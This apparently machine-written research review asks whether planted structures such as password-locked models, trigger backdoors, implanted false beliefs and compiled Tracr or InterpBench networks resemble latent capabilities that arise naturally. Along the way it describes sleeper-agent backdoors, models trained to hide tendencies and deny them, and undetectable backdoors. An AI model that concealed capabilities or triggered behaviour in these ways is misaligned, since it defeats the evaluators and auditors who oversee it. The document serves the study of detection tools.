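# How well planted dormant structure represents latent capabilities that emerge naturally in neural networks

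## What planted and naturally latent abilities are, and why researchers plant them

A latent capability is something a neural network can do internally, or after a small change to its weights, but does not show under ordinary prompting. Developers of large language models (networks trained on text to predict the next word) want to know which latent capabilities their models have, because a safety test that misses one understates what users may later get the model to do. Researchers have built tools to find these capabilities, but they mostly test the tools on networks in which they have hidden something themselves. It is an open question how closely these planted networks resemble the ones that ordinary training produces.

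Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, planted a latent ability by training language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a latent ability that nobody had set out to hide. They trained small image generators on coloured shapes, then asked for a combination missing from the training images. Adjusting values inside the network produced the right picture after about 6,000 training steps, whereas ordinary prompts worked only from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never in others.

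Park and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a concrete situation. For example, a bilingual person who always speaks one language at work is still competent in both.

Greenblatt and colleagues define more exact terms for language models. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability, so a request to imitate a professional translator qualifies but a prompt with a French–English dictionary pasted into it does not. The capability is hidden from a developer who does not know which prompt works. Their definition of possession leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, the further training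 of an already trained model. Other researchers count those as latent too, and this wider usage is better for safety purposes because anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it.

The wider usage does raise an awkward problem. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that was already there, and it can also teach a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical in a model's behaviour before the training starts. They propose to tell them apart by how much the model has to learn. Train on n examples in order, and record the prediction loss ℓ on each example just before the model updates on it. Then subtract the loss that the finished model would incur on n fresh examples:

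EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights before example i, and θ* for the final weights. The result, excess description length, measures how much generalizable information the weights absorbed from the data. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance. Sometimes one example is enough to bring out an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights instead and reports a similar result. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So "a small change" has no exact cutoff, but the typical cases differ enough for the term to be usable.

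Elicitation means bringing out a latent capability by prompting, fine-tuning or intervening on a model's internal values. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have elicited latent capabilities from models long after release. Dormant structure consists of the weights and activations that carry an ability or behaviour that is inactive on most inputs. A trigger is the feature of an input that switches the dormant behaviour on. It may be a password or something as ordinary as a topic of conversation.

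### Capabilities, behaviours and beliefs

Researchers use "hidden" to describe both capabilities and behaviours. A hidden capability is an ability, such as solving a programming problem that the model's ordinary answers get wrong, while a hidden behaviour, or disposition, is a tendency. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models around 14 tendencies, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and then trained the models not to confess them. Any competent chat model can already flatter, so training it to do so added an inclination rather than an ability.

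Implanted beliefs are another kind of planted structure. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as true, for instance that cakes normally bake at 450°F. They measured what they call belief depth by testing whether the claim turned up in tasks that involve it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether the model still affirmed it when challenged, including in a four-turn debate against a second model. They also tested whether the network's internal values for the claim resembled its values for true statements. This report follows the literature in using "belief" only as shorthand for doing well on tests like these.

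The categories can overlap in a single model. Training on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes produces broad misbehaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that in models with this planted misbehaviour, the internal representations of harmful false statements move towards the region that true statements occupy, and move much further than they do during role-play. Researchers who plant a behaviour may therefore also plant something like a belief.

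Most planted models carry a behaviour or a belief, though password-locked models are the main exception. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) examines 33 models, of which 20 carry false facts and 13 carry behaviours. The models in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) were planted with false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tabulates eleven earlier projects, which planted objectives, behaviours, decision rules, secrets and false facts.

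This imbalance matters because a tool that is good at detecting simple habits could be poor at detecting complex skills. A habit of mentioning submarines might need little more than making certain words more likely, whereas writing working code needs a good deal of internal machinery. The password-locked models are a mixed case, because pretraining supplied much of their skill and Greenblatt and colleagues planted the lock.

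### The ground-truth problem

Researchers plant abilities so that they can check a detection tool's results against a known answer. Ordinary models presumably contain latent capabilities too, but nobody can check a tool's results against them. If a tool flags a hidden ability in an ordinary model, the ability may be there and nobody has found the right prompt, or the tool may be wrong. If the tool flags nothing, the model may have no hidden ability, or the tool may have missed one. More prompting does not settle the question, because an untried prompt might still work. Greenblatt and colleagues add that only a few natural failures of elicitation are known, too few for systematic study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies planted misbehaviour for similar reasons, because the truth about natural cases is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control.

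Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, has a poor record when researchers have no known answer to check their explanations against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, criticizes the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions. Faithful explanations of a network are hard to tell from merely plausible ones. In one case the review describes, human annotators interpreted the same internal directions of a language model very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from.

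Researchers plant an ability in a network so that they know what a detection tool should find. They then run the tool and count how often it finds what they planted. The planted network serves as a positive control, a test case known to contain the thing sought, which shows whether the tool can find it at all. An untouched copy of the same network can serve as the matching negative control.

A network that researchers have deliberately trained to show a chosen behaviour, so that they can study the behaviour or the tools for finding it, is a model organism. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such networks to laboratory mice with induced diseases. The term took hold in AI safety after Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, proposed building them because strong evidence about deceptive AI systems hardly existed. (Sharkey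 and colleagues use the term in its older biological sense, for a standard specimen that everyone studies, like the fruit fly.)

Planting an ability sacrifices some realism for control, as Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Pando*. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules over ten listed attributes, so that they knew exactly which attributes decided each answer. They argue that failures are still informative, since a tool that struggles in a simple and favourable setting is unlikely to manage a harder one. That is a reasonable defence of negative results, provided the planted setting really is easier, but it does not support positive results. Positive results depend on an assumption that Wang and colleagues identify as implicit in the whole practice, that planted models are representative enough of deployed ones for the findings to carry over.

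### Some technical vocabulary

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the network computes a vector of numbers, its activation. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

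h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) comes from the attention part of the layer, which draws in information from other tokens, and f(l) from its feed-forward part. Each layer adds to a running total, and that running total is the residual stream. Most of the detectors discussed below read from it.

A linear probe is the simplest such detector. Researchers collect activations from inputs with some property and inputs without it, then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, is high for the first set and low for the second. The separability of the two sets is how well they can be told apart. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5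 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not whether the network uses that information.

A circuit is a pathway of connected components that together do an identifiable job. In a well-known small example, one attention head records which token came before the current one, and a second head uses that record to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Circuits are harder to trace because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. The features overlap, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated ones.

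Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give a target answer to a prompt by raising that answer's probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trainsLit on a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, raising the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Model diffing compares a network's internals before and after training. The simplest version subtracts the old activations from the new ones on the same text. Model diffing requires a copy of the model from before training, which an outside auditor may not have.

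### Ways of planting

The methods differ in how much of the answer the researcher ends up knowing.

- Compiling weights. Researchers write a small program and translate it directly into the weights of a network that executes it. No training takes place, and the researchers know what every part does.
- Constraining training. The network learns from data, but the procedure also forces it to follow a chosen internal plan. In interchange intervention training, researchers swap internal values between two inputs and penalise the network whenever its output differs from what the plan predicts.
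- Training with a trigger. The data pair one kind of answer with inputs that contain the trigger and another kind with inputs that lack it. Password-locked models belong here, as do models with backdoors, whose trigger sets off bad behaviour.
- Narrow fine-tuning. Researchers take a finished model and train it further on data concentrated on one behaviour or topic. The data may be example conversations or, as with the cake-baking claim, documents that describe a world in which the claim holds. Some researchers dilute the data with unrelated text.
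- Integrated training. Szablewski and colleagues reran the DPO stage of an openly documented model, OLMo 2, after altering part of the original data. They wanted to approximate what the data would have looked like had it been consistent with the quirk from the start.

The categories overlap somewhat, since most training with triggers is fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues also used distillation, which trains a clean model on the outputs of one that already has the planted behaviour.

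Researchers can check a tool's account of the mechanism in a compiled network, but in a fine-tuned one they can usually check only its account of the behaviour, because they chose the data and training determined the weights. Zhong and colleagues, for example, know which attributes drive each model's decisions, but they do not claim that the network stores its rule as an explicit decision tree. For most planted models, then, the "known ground truth" covers the behaviour but not the mechanism.

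### Three suspected differences

There are three main reasons to suspect that the structure researchers plant does not resemble the latent abilities that emerge from training that did not aim at them.

One possible difference between planted and natural abilities is sparsity. Training on a single narrow behaviour may write it into a few directions or a small set of weights. An ability learned over the whole of pretraining may instead be spread across many components that also serve ordinary skills (entanglement). A tool that looks for one strong, isolated signal would then do well on planted models, but this would be little evidence that it works on natural ones.

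Even a widely distributed signal can be easy to read if it always points in the same direction in activation space. If planting produces activations that a linear probe can sort almost perfectly, a high AUROC on planted models may reflect how separable planting made the activations more than how good the probe is.

Planted and natural abilities can also have different kinds of triggers. A password is a fixed string with no other role in the language, and training ties it to one sharp change in output. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a very different natural case, in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. People can convey a lack of education in many ways, and this cue is connected to everything else the model has learned about how people talk.

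## The theoretical case that planting produces simpler structure

Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the target answers. Researchers who plant a behaviour use a very different loss from the one that produces ordinary skills, so there is some reason to expect a different structure inside the network. The argument depends on which solution needs the smallest change to the weights. Training is not guaranteed to find that solution, so the argument supports only an expectation about the structure.

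### Why a trigger should produce a gate

Let t(x) be 1 if the prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Let A(x) be the training answer for a triggered prompt and B(x) the training answer for any other. If both groups count equally, the loss is

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, A(x)) | t(x) = 1] + E[ℓ(θ; x, B(x)) | t(x) = 0]

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the loss on one example and E is an average.

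Suppose the model can already produce both kinds of answer. That is roughly true of a password-locked model, since a capable model has little trouble imitating a weak one. Training then has very little to add. The model needs to compute t(x), which is a single bit, and use it to choose between two things it can already do. A cheap way to do so is

h′(x) = h(x) + g(x)·v

where h(x) is the activation before planting, g(x) is a gate that is close to 1 when the trigger is present and close to 0 otherwise, and v is a fixed vector that tips the later layers from B to A. The work of composing each answer stays where it was.

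If this is right, the trigger shifts the activations of every prompt that contains it by the same vector, which a linear probe can detect very easily. Training should also make the gate sharp, because a half-open gate mixes the two kinds of answer and raises the loss on both groups of prompts. This fits Anthropic's 2024 finding that, in its backdoored "sleeper agents", a prominent linear direction in the activations shows whether a prompt will set off the behaviour.

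The training loss constrains only the outputs, and many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. A network could recompute the trigger separately in every layer, or mix that computation with its processing of the prompt's topic. There is still reason to expect something simpler, because fine-tuning starts from an already trained model and usually changes it little. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites several earlier studies that found that fine-tuned models stay close to their pretrained weights and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the model already has.

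In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a solution even simpler than a gate. They wanted Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They trained a single steering vector, a fixed vector that they added to the activations at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model then chose correctly on nearly all new prompts of the same kind, although one would expect a constant addition to fail because it contains no gate.

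Their tentative explanation is that the gate existed before the backdoor was trained. Attention works by matching a query at one token against keys at other tokens and copying information from those that match. The trigger's tokens may already have carried information that leaned towards risk, and the added vector changed the query at the last token so that attention copied this information over. When the researchers restored the original queries, the backdoor stopped working. On this explanation, training added something very simple, and the conditional part of the behaviour relied on machinery built in pretraining, so examining the added vector alone would not reveal the gate.

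### Why uniform data should produce a constant shift

Many planted models have no trigger. When researchers fine-tune a model on a single subject, such as the false claims about cake baking, training can reach a different simple solution.

Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 documents about cakes, and the same trainable vector b is added to its activations on every input. The gradient for b is the average of the gradients from the individual documents. Each of these has a part common to all the documents, because they are all about cakes, and a part specific to that document. If the shared part has size 1 and the specific parts have size 10 but point in unrelated directions, averaging leaves the shared part at 1 and shrinks the specific parts to about 10/√10,000 = 0.1. Training therefore moves b in the shared direction, which makes cake-related words more likely on every input. Nothing in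 the data opposes this, because the documents cover no other subject.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* proposes this explanation for the traces it measures, and treats the shift as a form of overfitting. Wang, Engels and colleagues found something similar in a model trained, without a trigger, to prefer risky options or safe ones. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. They then examined the vectors the add-on contributed at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line. However, they had restricted the add-on to the feed-forward part of a single layer, which limits how complicated its effect could be.

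The argument from uniform data applies to a particular training recipe. If researchers mix in unrelated text, a constant lean towards cakes raises the loss on that text, so the model does better by learning when to lean that way. The simplest solution then depends on the input, as it does with a trigger, but the cue is a whole subject that can come up in many ways.

### Why varied data should produce sharing

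Pretraining averages the loss over text of every kind, and no part of that loss targets a particular latent ability. A model learns to translate from French partly because some web pages contain translations. But the components that recognize French verbs also lower the loss on French novels, and the ones that track who did what to whom lower it on nearly all text. Such components receive useful gradient from many kinds of text, while one that serves only translation receives it only when translations come up. Because the network has limited capacity, one would expect training to favour shared components.

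Sharkey and colleagues call it a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalize because they share computation across cases. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) cite supporting experiments in which small recurrent networks trained on related tasks reused what they had learned in new combinations.

Ordinary data also lack the contrast that a trigger supplies. Pretraining data do not usually pair the same question with a good answer in one place and a bad answer in another, so nothing pushes the network to compute a clean binary signal for whether an ability is in use. Internet text is a partial exception, because it comes from both strong and weak writers, and a model has to estimate a writer's competence to predict the text well. That estimate could switch abilities on and off much as a password does, but it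 would vary by degree and depend on many cues.

This last part of the argument is weaker than the other two. It gives a reason for natural abilities to share parts with other skills, but it does not show that they are hard to detect. Separating four properties that are often grouped together as "simple" helps explain why.

### Sparse, localized, separable and entangled

- Sparse structure uses few parts, such as few directions, few neurons or few weights.
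- Localized structure has its parts close together, for instance in a single layer.
- Linearly separable structure produces activations that a linear probe can sort.
- Entangled structure shares directions, neurons or circuits with ordinary skills.

A change can easily have some of these properties without the others. Changing one neuron in every layer is sparse but not localized. A single direction is sparse if one counts directions, but it usually involves every neuron in the layer to some degree, so it is dense if one counts neurons. (Work on superposition uses "sparse" in yet another sense, for a feature that is active on few inputs.) The steering-vector backdoor is one direction in one layer, so it is both sparse and localized, but it is still entangled because it works only through attention circuits that the model already had.

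Two abilities can be entangled by sharing a circuit or by sharing a direction. If they share a circuit, removing one may damage the other, but a linear probe may still detect each of them well. A linear probe has trouble only when they share a direction, because activity from one then shows up in the probe's reading of the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that activations with and without some property differ by 4 units along one direction, and that the noise along this direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in score between a random positive case and a random negative one then has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that the positive case scores higher is

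AUROC = Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If the signal is instead spread over 1,600 neurons, each shifting by only 0.1 with its own independent noise of standard deviation 1, a single neuron is almost useless, with an AUROC of about 0.53. But if a probe gives every neuron a weight of 1/40, the shifts add up to 1,600 × 0.1/40 = 4, the noises combine to a standard deviation of 1, and AUROC is 0.998 again. The probe separates the two cases as well as before, but it needs more training examples to fit so many weights.

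Go back to the single direction and let it carry some ordinary activity as well, such as how formal the text is, with a standard deviation of 3. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(1 + 9) = √10, and

AUROC = Φ(4/(√10·√2)) ≈ 0.81

The signal is as large as before, but the probe now ranks nearly one pair in five incorrectly. Adding neurons helps little. If the signal and the ordinary activity spread across the population in the same pattern, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles both but leaves the independent noise at 1. AUROC then rises only to about 0.82, and no number of neurons can raise it above 0.83.

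Neuroscientists have studied the same problem in brains. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (2018) explains that noise which looks exactly like the signal does not average away as one adds neurons. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, use a formula for the information available to a linear decoder:

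I = Σᵢ |s|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

Here |s| is the size of the signal, λᵢ is the variance of the i-th component of the noise, and θᵢ is the angle between that component and the signal. Strong noise reduces the information to the extent that it lines up with the signal. In the worked example, the information falls from 16 to 1.6.

How closely the noise aligns with the signal is an empirical question. Moosavi and colleagues analysed recordings of roughly 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice that were viewing striped patterns. The strongest noise aligned with the signal enough to make the neurons partly redundant, but too weakly to cap the information they carried, whereas earlier studies had reported a cap. So entanglement is a matter of degree, at least in mice, and natural structure is not necessarily buried.

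The fall to 0.81 also depends on there being no other direction that lets the probe cancel the shared activity. Suppose a second direction carries the same ordinary activity and independent noise of standard deviation 1, but none of the signal. If the probe subtracts the second reading from the first, the ordinary activity disappears and the signal of 4 remains. The standard deviation of the noise grows to √2, so AUROC recovers to Φ(2), or about 0.98.

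*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector along which a network writes a feature from the vector a probe uses to read it. A feature is any property of the text, such as being about cats or having a happy tone. The network's vectors for "cat" and "happy" can overlap considerably, and a probe can still read "cat" perfectly if its vector is at right angles to the network's vector for "happy". This requires a spare direction, which a crowded layer may not have.

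### Natural abilities may be separable too

The best reason to doubt the theoretical case is the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks store concepts as directions in activation space. In the notation of Garg and colleagues, the activation for a text x is approximately

h(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

where zᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present and aᵢ is its direction. If natural abilities work like this, a probe might read them about as easily as it reads planted ones. There is even a reason to expect it. Each part of a transformer begins by taking linear combinations of its input, so a feature that a linear probe can read is also one that the next layer can use at once.

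Vafidis and colleagues go further and prove a result that reverses the argument from varied data. They consider a system that sees noisy observations of a few hidden quantities and has to answer many yes-or-no questions about which side of various boundaries those quantities fall on. Because of the noise, the best answer to each question is a probability, which reveals how far the quantities lie from that boundary. Enough distances from different boundaries fix the position of the quantities, much as distances from several landmarks fix a location on a map. So a system that answers all the questions optimally must contain an estimate of the hidden quantities, and under mild conditions a linear probe can read it. As the number of questions grows well beyond the number of quantities, the system represents the quantities along nearly perpendicular directions. The transformers they trained separated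 the quantities with fewer questions than the theory required.

On this account, varied training makes the underlying factors cleaner because many tasks reuse them. Natural abilities can therefore share parts without being hard to probe.

The theorem covers only a few quantities in a network with plenty of room, whereas language models are thought to rely heavily on superposition. Garg and colleagues derive how many neurons a layer needs when at most k of its features are active at once. The number grows roughly in proportion to k if the decoder may use any method, but roughly with k² if the decoder must be linear. Between these two sizes, a network can write overlapping features as directions that some decoder can recover but no linear probe can read accurately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this non-linear superposition. The neuron bounds assume accurate recovery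 of every permitted combination of features, so a probe could fail that standard and still achieve a respectable AUROC on typical text.

Crowding also depends on the size of the network. In the models trained for *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), wide enough layers gave every feature a substantial vector, but narrow layers gave some features near-zero vectors, even though the features were statistically alike. This alone could shrink the gap between planted and natural structure in larger models.

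Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong version, that all of them are. The success of probes and steering vectors supports the weak version, but some studies have shown that the strong version is false for particular models. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), researchers have not agreed on how to formulate the hypothesis, and features that encode a value may be an exception to it. Integers, for example, can lie along a helix in a language model's activations.

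A more basic difficulty is that the linear representation hypothesis is about concepts, and an ability is more than a concept. A probe might easily detect that a prompt asks for a computer program, but it does not follow that any direction encodes whether the model could write a good one if prompted in the right way.

### Planted structure need not be simple

Planted structure may also be no simpler than natural structure if planting draws on the same features as the model's other behavior. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest, in what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, that the base model already represents the concept in question and fine-tuning only steers the model towards it. This would explain why their models generalized so far beyond the training data. If they are right, a planted preference for risk would be about as entangled as the model's ordinary concept of risk.

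Some of their own results don't fit a simple version of this idea well. In one task, a code name such as "City 12345" stood for a real city. The obvious vector to learn was the difference between the city's activations and the code name's, but the learned vectors were very different. In a similar task with disguised mathematical functions, training runs from different random starts also produced vectors that differed from one another. If planting reuses existing features, many different vectors seem able to activate them.

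Triggers can also be natural. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is in principle indistinguishable from a feature that was already there. An attacker can choose something rare but ordinary as the trigger, and does not even need to alter the data. For example, a tennis ball in the picture already works as a trigger for models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The gate argument gives no reason to think that a gate tied to tennis balls would stand out from the network's other responses to objects. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, at the extreme, a malicious trainer can make planted structure harder to find than anything natural.

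## Evidence from networks whose weights were compiled or constrained

The theoretical arguments only predict what training will probably produce. In a compiled network, researchers know the mechanism for certain, but the network looks very different from an ordinary trained one. Since 2023, several groups have tried to make compiled networks more realistic while still knowing how they work, which has proved difficult.

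### How Tracr turns a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler for RASP, a small programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 so that each instruction matches something a transformer can do. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each token separately, which a feed-forward layer can do. For each token, a select-aggregate instruction picks which tokens to look at and averages a value over them, which is roughly what an attention head does.

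Their main example, frac_prevs, computes at every position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages is_x over each selection and gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

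Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each node separately into an attention or feed-forward block from a hand-built library, then assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Next, it builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to the others and reserved for that variable in every layer. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

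For frac_prevs this produces a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of the token's identity, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. One feed-forward layer writes is_x, the attention layer after it writes frac_prevs, and the network's two remaining layers do nothing.

A compiled network is sparse, localized, linearly separable and free of entanglement by construction. A linear probe for is_x needs to read only one coordinate, so an AUROC of 1.0 doesn't show that the probe is good. Lindner and colleagues warn that interpretability tools may rely on these properties, and they treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

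A tool can do well on compiled networks by learning what compiled weights look like. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from their compiled weights alone, using about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. It reproduced 26% of the test programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. They credit the simple form of the compiled weights, and point out that gradient descent produces dense weights with no such visible structure. Their decompiler is therefore unlikely to work on an ordinary network.

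Compiled networks remain useful when a researcher needs to know a network's mechanism for certain. For example, *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect the letter a followed by b. One uses a single joint rule, while the other checks separately that the previous letter is a and the current one is b. The two networks agree at all 98 positions tested, so their behaviour on those inputs cannot distinguish them.

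### What compression does to a known program

Real networks store features in superposition, and Tracr's networks do not. To close this gap, Lindner and colleagues squeezed the residual stream from D dimensions into a smaller number d. They inserted a matrix W wherever a layer writes to the stream and its transpose wherever a layer reads from it. They then froze all the other weights and trained W to minimize

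L = L_out + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)‖²

where L_out is the error in the final output, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the compiled network, and ĥᵢ is the output of the same layer after compression.

The frac_prevs network worked essentially as well with about 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs (is_x, frac_prevs and whether the token is "x") mostly had their own dimensions. The dimensions for the letters a, b and c disappeared because the program never uses them. The position variables overlapped, giving a small example of superposition in which every variable is labelled.

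The results for sort_unique were less reassuring. This program sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one, then moving it to the target position given by that count. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, yet the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled network's stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The discrepancy came from the target position, which the compiled network represents with a separate dimension for each possible position and the compressed one seems to store as a single number.

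Although the loss explicitly rewarded matching the original layer outputs and only W could change, training produced a different encoding. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback, because the compiler's labels no longer describe exactly what the network does. So even light training makes a network more realistic but its ground truth less certain. Fine-tuning a whole language model gives training far more freedom, so researchers who do it have less reason to assume that they got the mechanism they intended.

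### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, tried to get realistic weights by training new transformers from scratch, using compiled Tracr networks as a guide. They objected that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. Compressing the residual stream doesn't fix this, because components that were entirely zero stay in the network.

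Their starting point was interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues had introduced in 2022. Suppose the program adds three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c, and that one attention head is supposed to hold a + b. Run the network on a base input, say 2, 3, 4, but replace that head's activations with the ones it has on a source input, say 10, 20, 30. If the head really holds a + b, the output should be 30 + 4 = 34. The training loss penalizes any difference from this prediction:

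L_interchange = Σ Loss(P(b, s, V), N(b, s, π(V)))

Here P(b, s, V) is the program's output on base input b when variable V takes its value from source input s. N is the network's output under the matching swap, and π(V) is the set of components assigned to V.

This loss leaves a loophole. It never disturbs components that the plan does not mention, so these can take over some of the work. Gupta and colleagues found that they did, and added a strictness loss:

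L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, N(b, s, U))

where U is a component outside the planned circuit and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. Swapping U's activations should make no difference, so the network has to do the work elsewhere. A third loss term rewards correct answers when nothing has been swapped. The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a simplified circuit from the research literature.

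To test how realistic these networks were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with networks trained normally on the same tasks. They measured the difference between the two weight histograms using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. They also used ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, at various levels of strictness. At each level they removed everything ACDC classified as irrelevant and checked whether accuracy fell in the same pattern as in a normal network.

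| Kind of network | Distance of weight histogram from normal (frac_prevs) | Correlation with normal network's accuracy (average of five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Interchange loss only | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Interchange and strictness losses | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Both trained versions are clearly closer to normal than the compiled one. The version with the better-controlled circuit is slightly less natural, which would fit the tension the compression experiments suggest, but the authors consider the difference too small to support any substantial claim.

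A weight histogram can establish little, because shuffling the entries of a weight matrix leaves its histogram unchanged but destroys whatever the matrix computes. The histograms do rule out the most obvious sign of artificial structure, a network consisting mostly of zeros. ACDC's performance is more informative. It generally recovered the circuits in the compiled networks at least as well as those in the trained ones, which suggests that more realistic weights make circuits harder to find.

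### How the choice of networks changed the ranking of tools

Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of their networks to compare several ways of finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes connections that barely affect the result. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to find which components it can switch off. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once, and a refined version uses integrated gradients to smooth those estimates. They scored each method by its AUROC for distinguishing connections inside the true circuit from those outside it.

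ACDC scored higher than subnetwork probing in about 74% of random pairings of their scores (p about 0.0004). In earlier tests, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, the two had performed about equally well. ACDC also clearly beat plain edge attribution patching, but it did not clearly beat the version with integrated gradients (p about 0.10).

Better ground truth may have revealed a difference that the older ground truth had obscured, but the difference may also come partly from how the networks were trained. The authors found unusually small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every intervention test. They suspect that the small gradients handicapped subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching, which both rely on gradients, but they had not tested this explanation. It is also incomplete, because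 integrated gradients did well on the same networks.

InterpBench may also favour ACDC because its training losses define the circuit by the effects of swapping activations, and ACDC searches for circuits by intervening on activations too. This resemblance to the planting procedure could give ACDC an advantage that it would lose on a normal network. Even without this bias, ACDC's lead on InterpBench is weak evidence that it would lead on natural circuits.

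### How much of the ground truth survives

The circuits in InterpBench are also less certain than the phrase "known by construction" suggests. Swapping the activations of any single component outside the circuit had almost no effect, as intended. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all the outside components with their averages at once, the frac_prevs network's accuracy fell to zero (an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the right fraction). The classification networks kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Such a drastic change can disrupt any network, so the result doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong. However, Gupta and colleagues concede, based on a related test that set activations to zero, that the circuits may not be entirely true.

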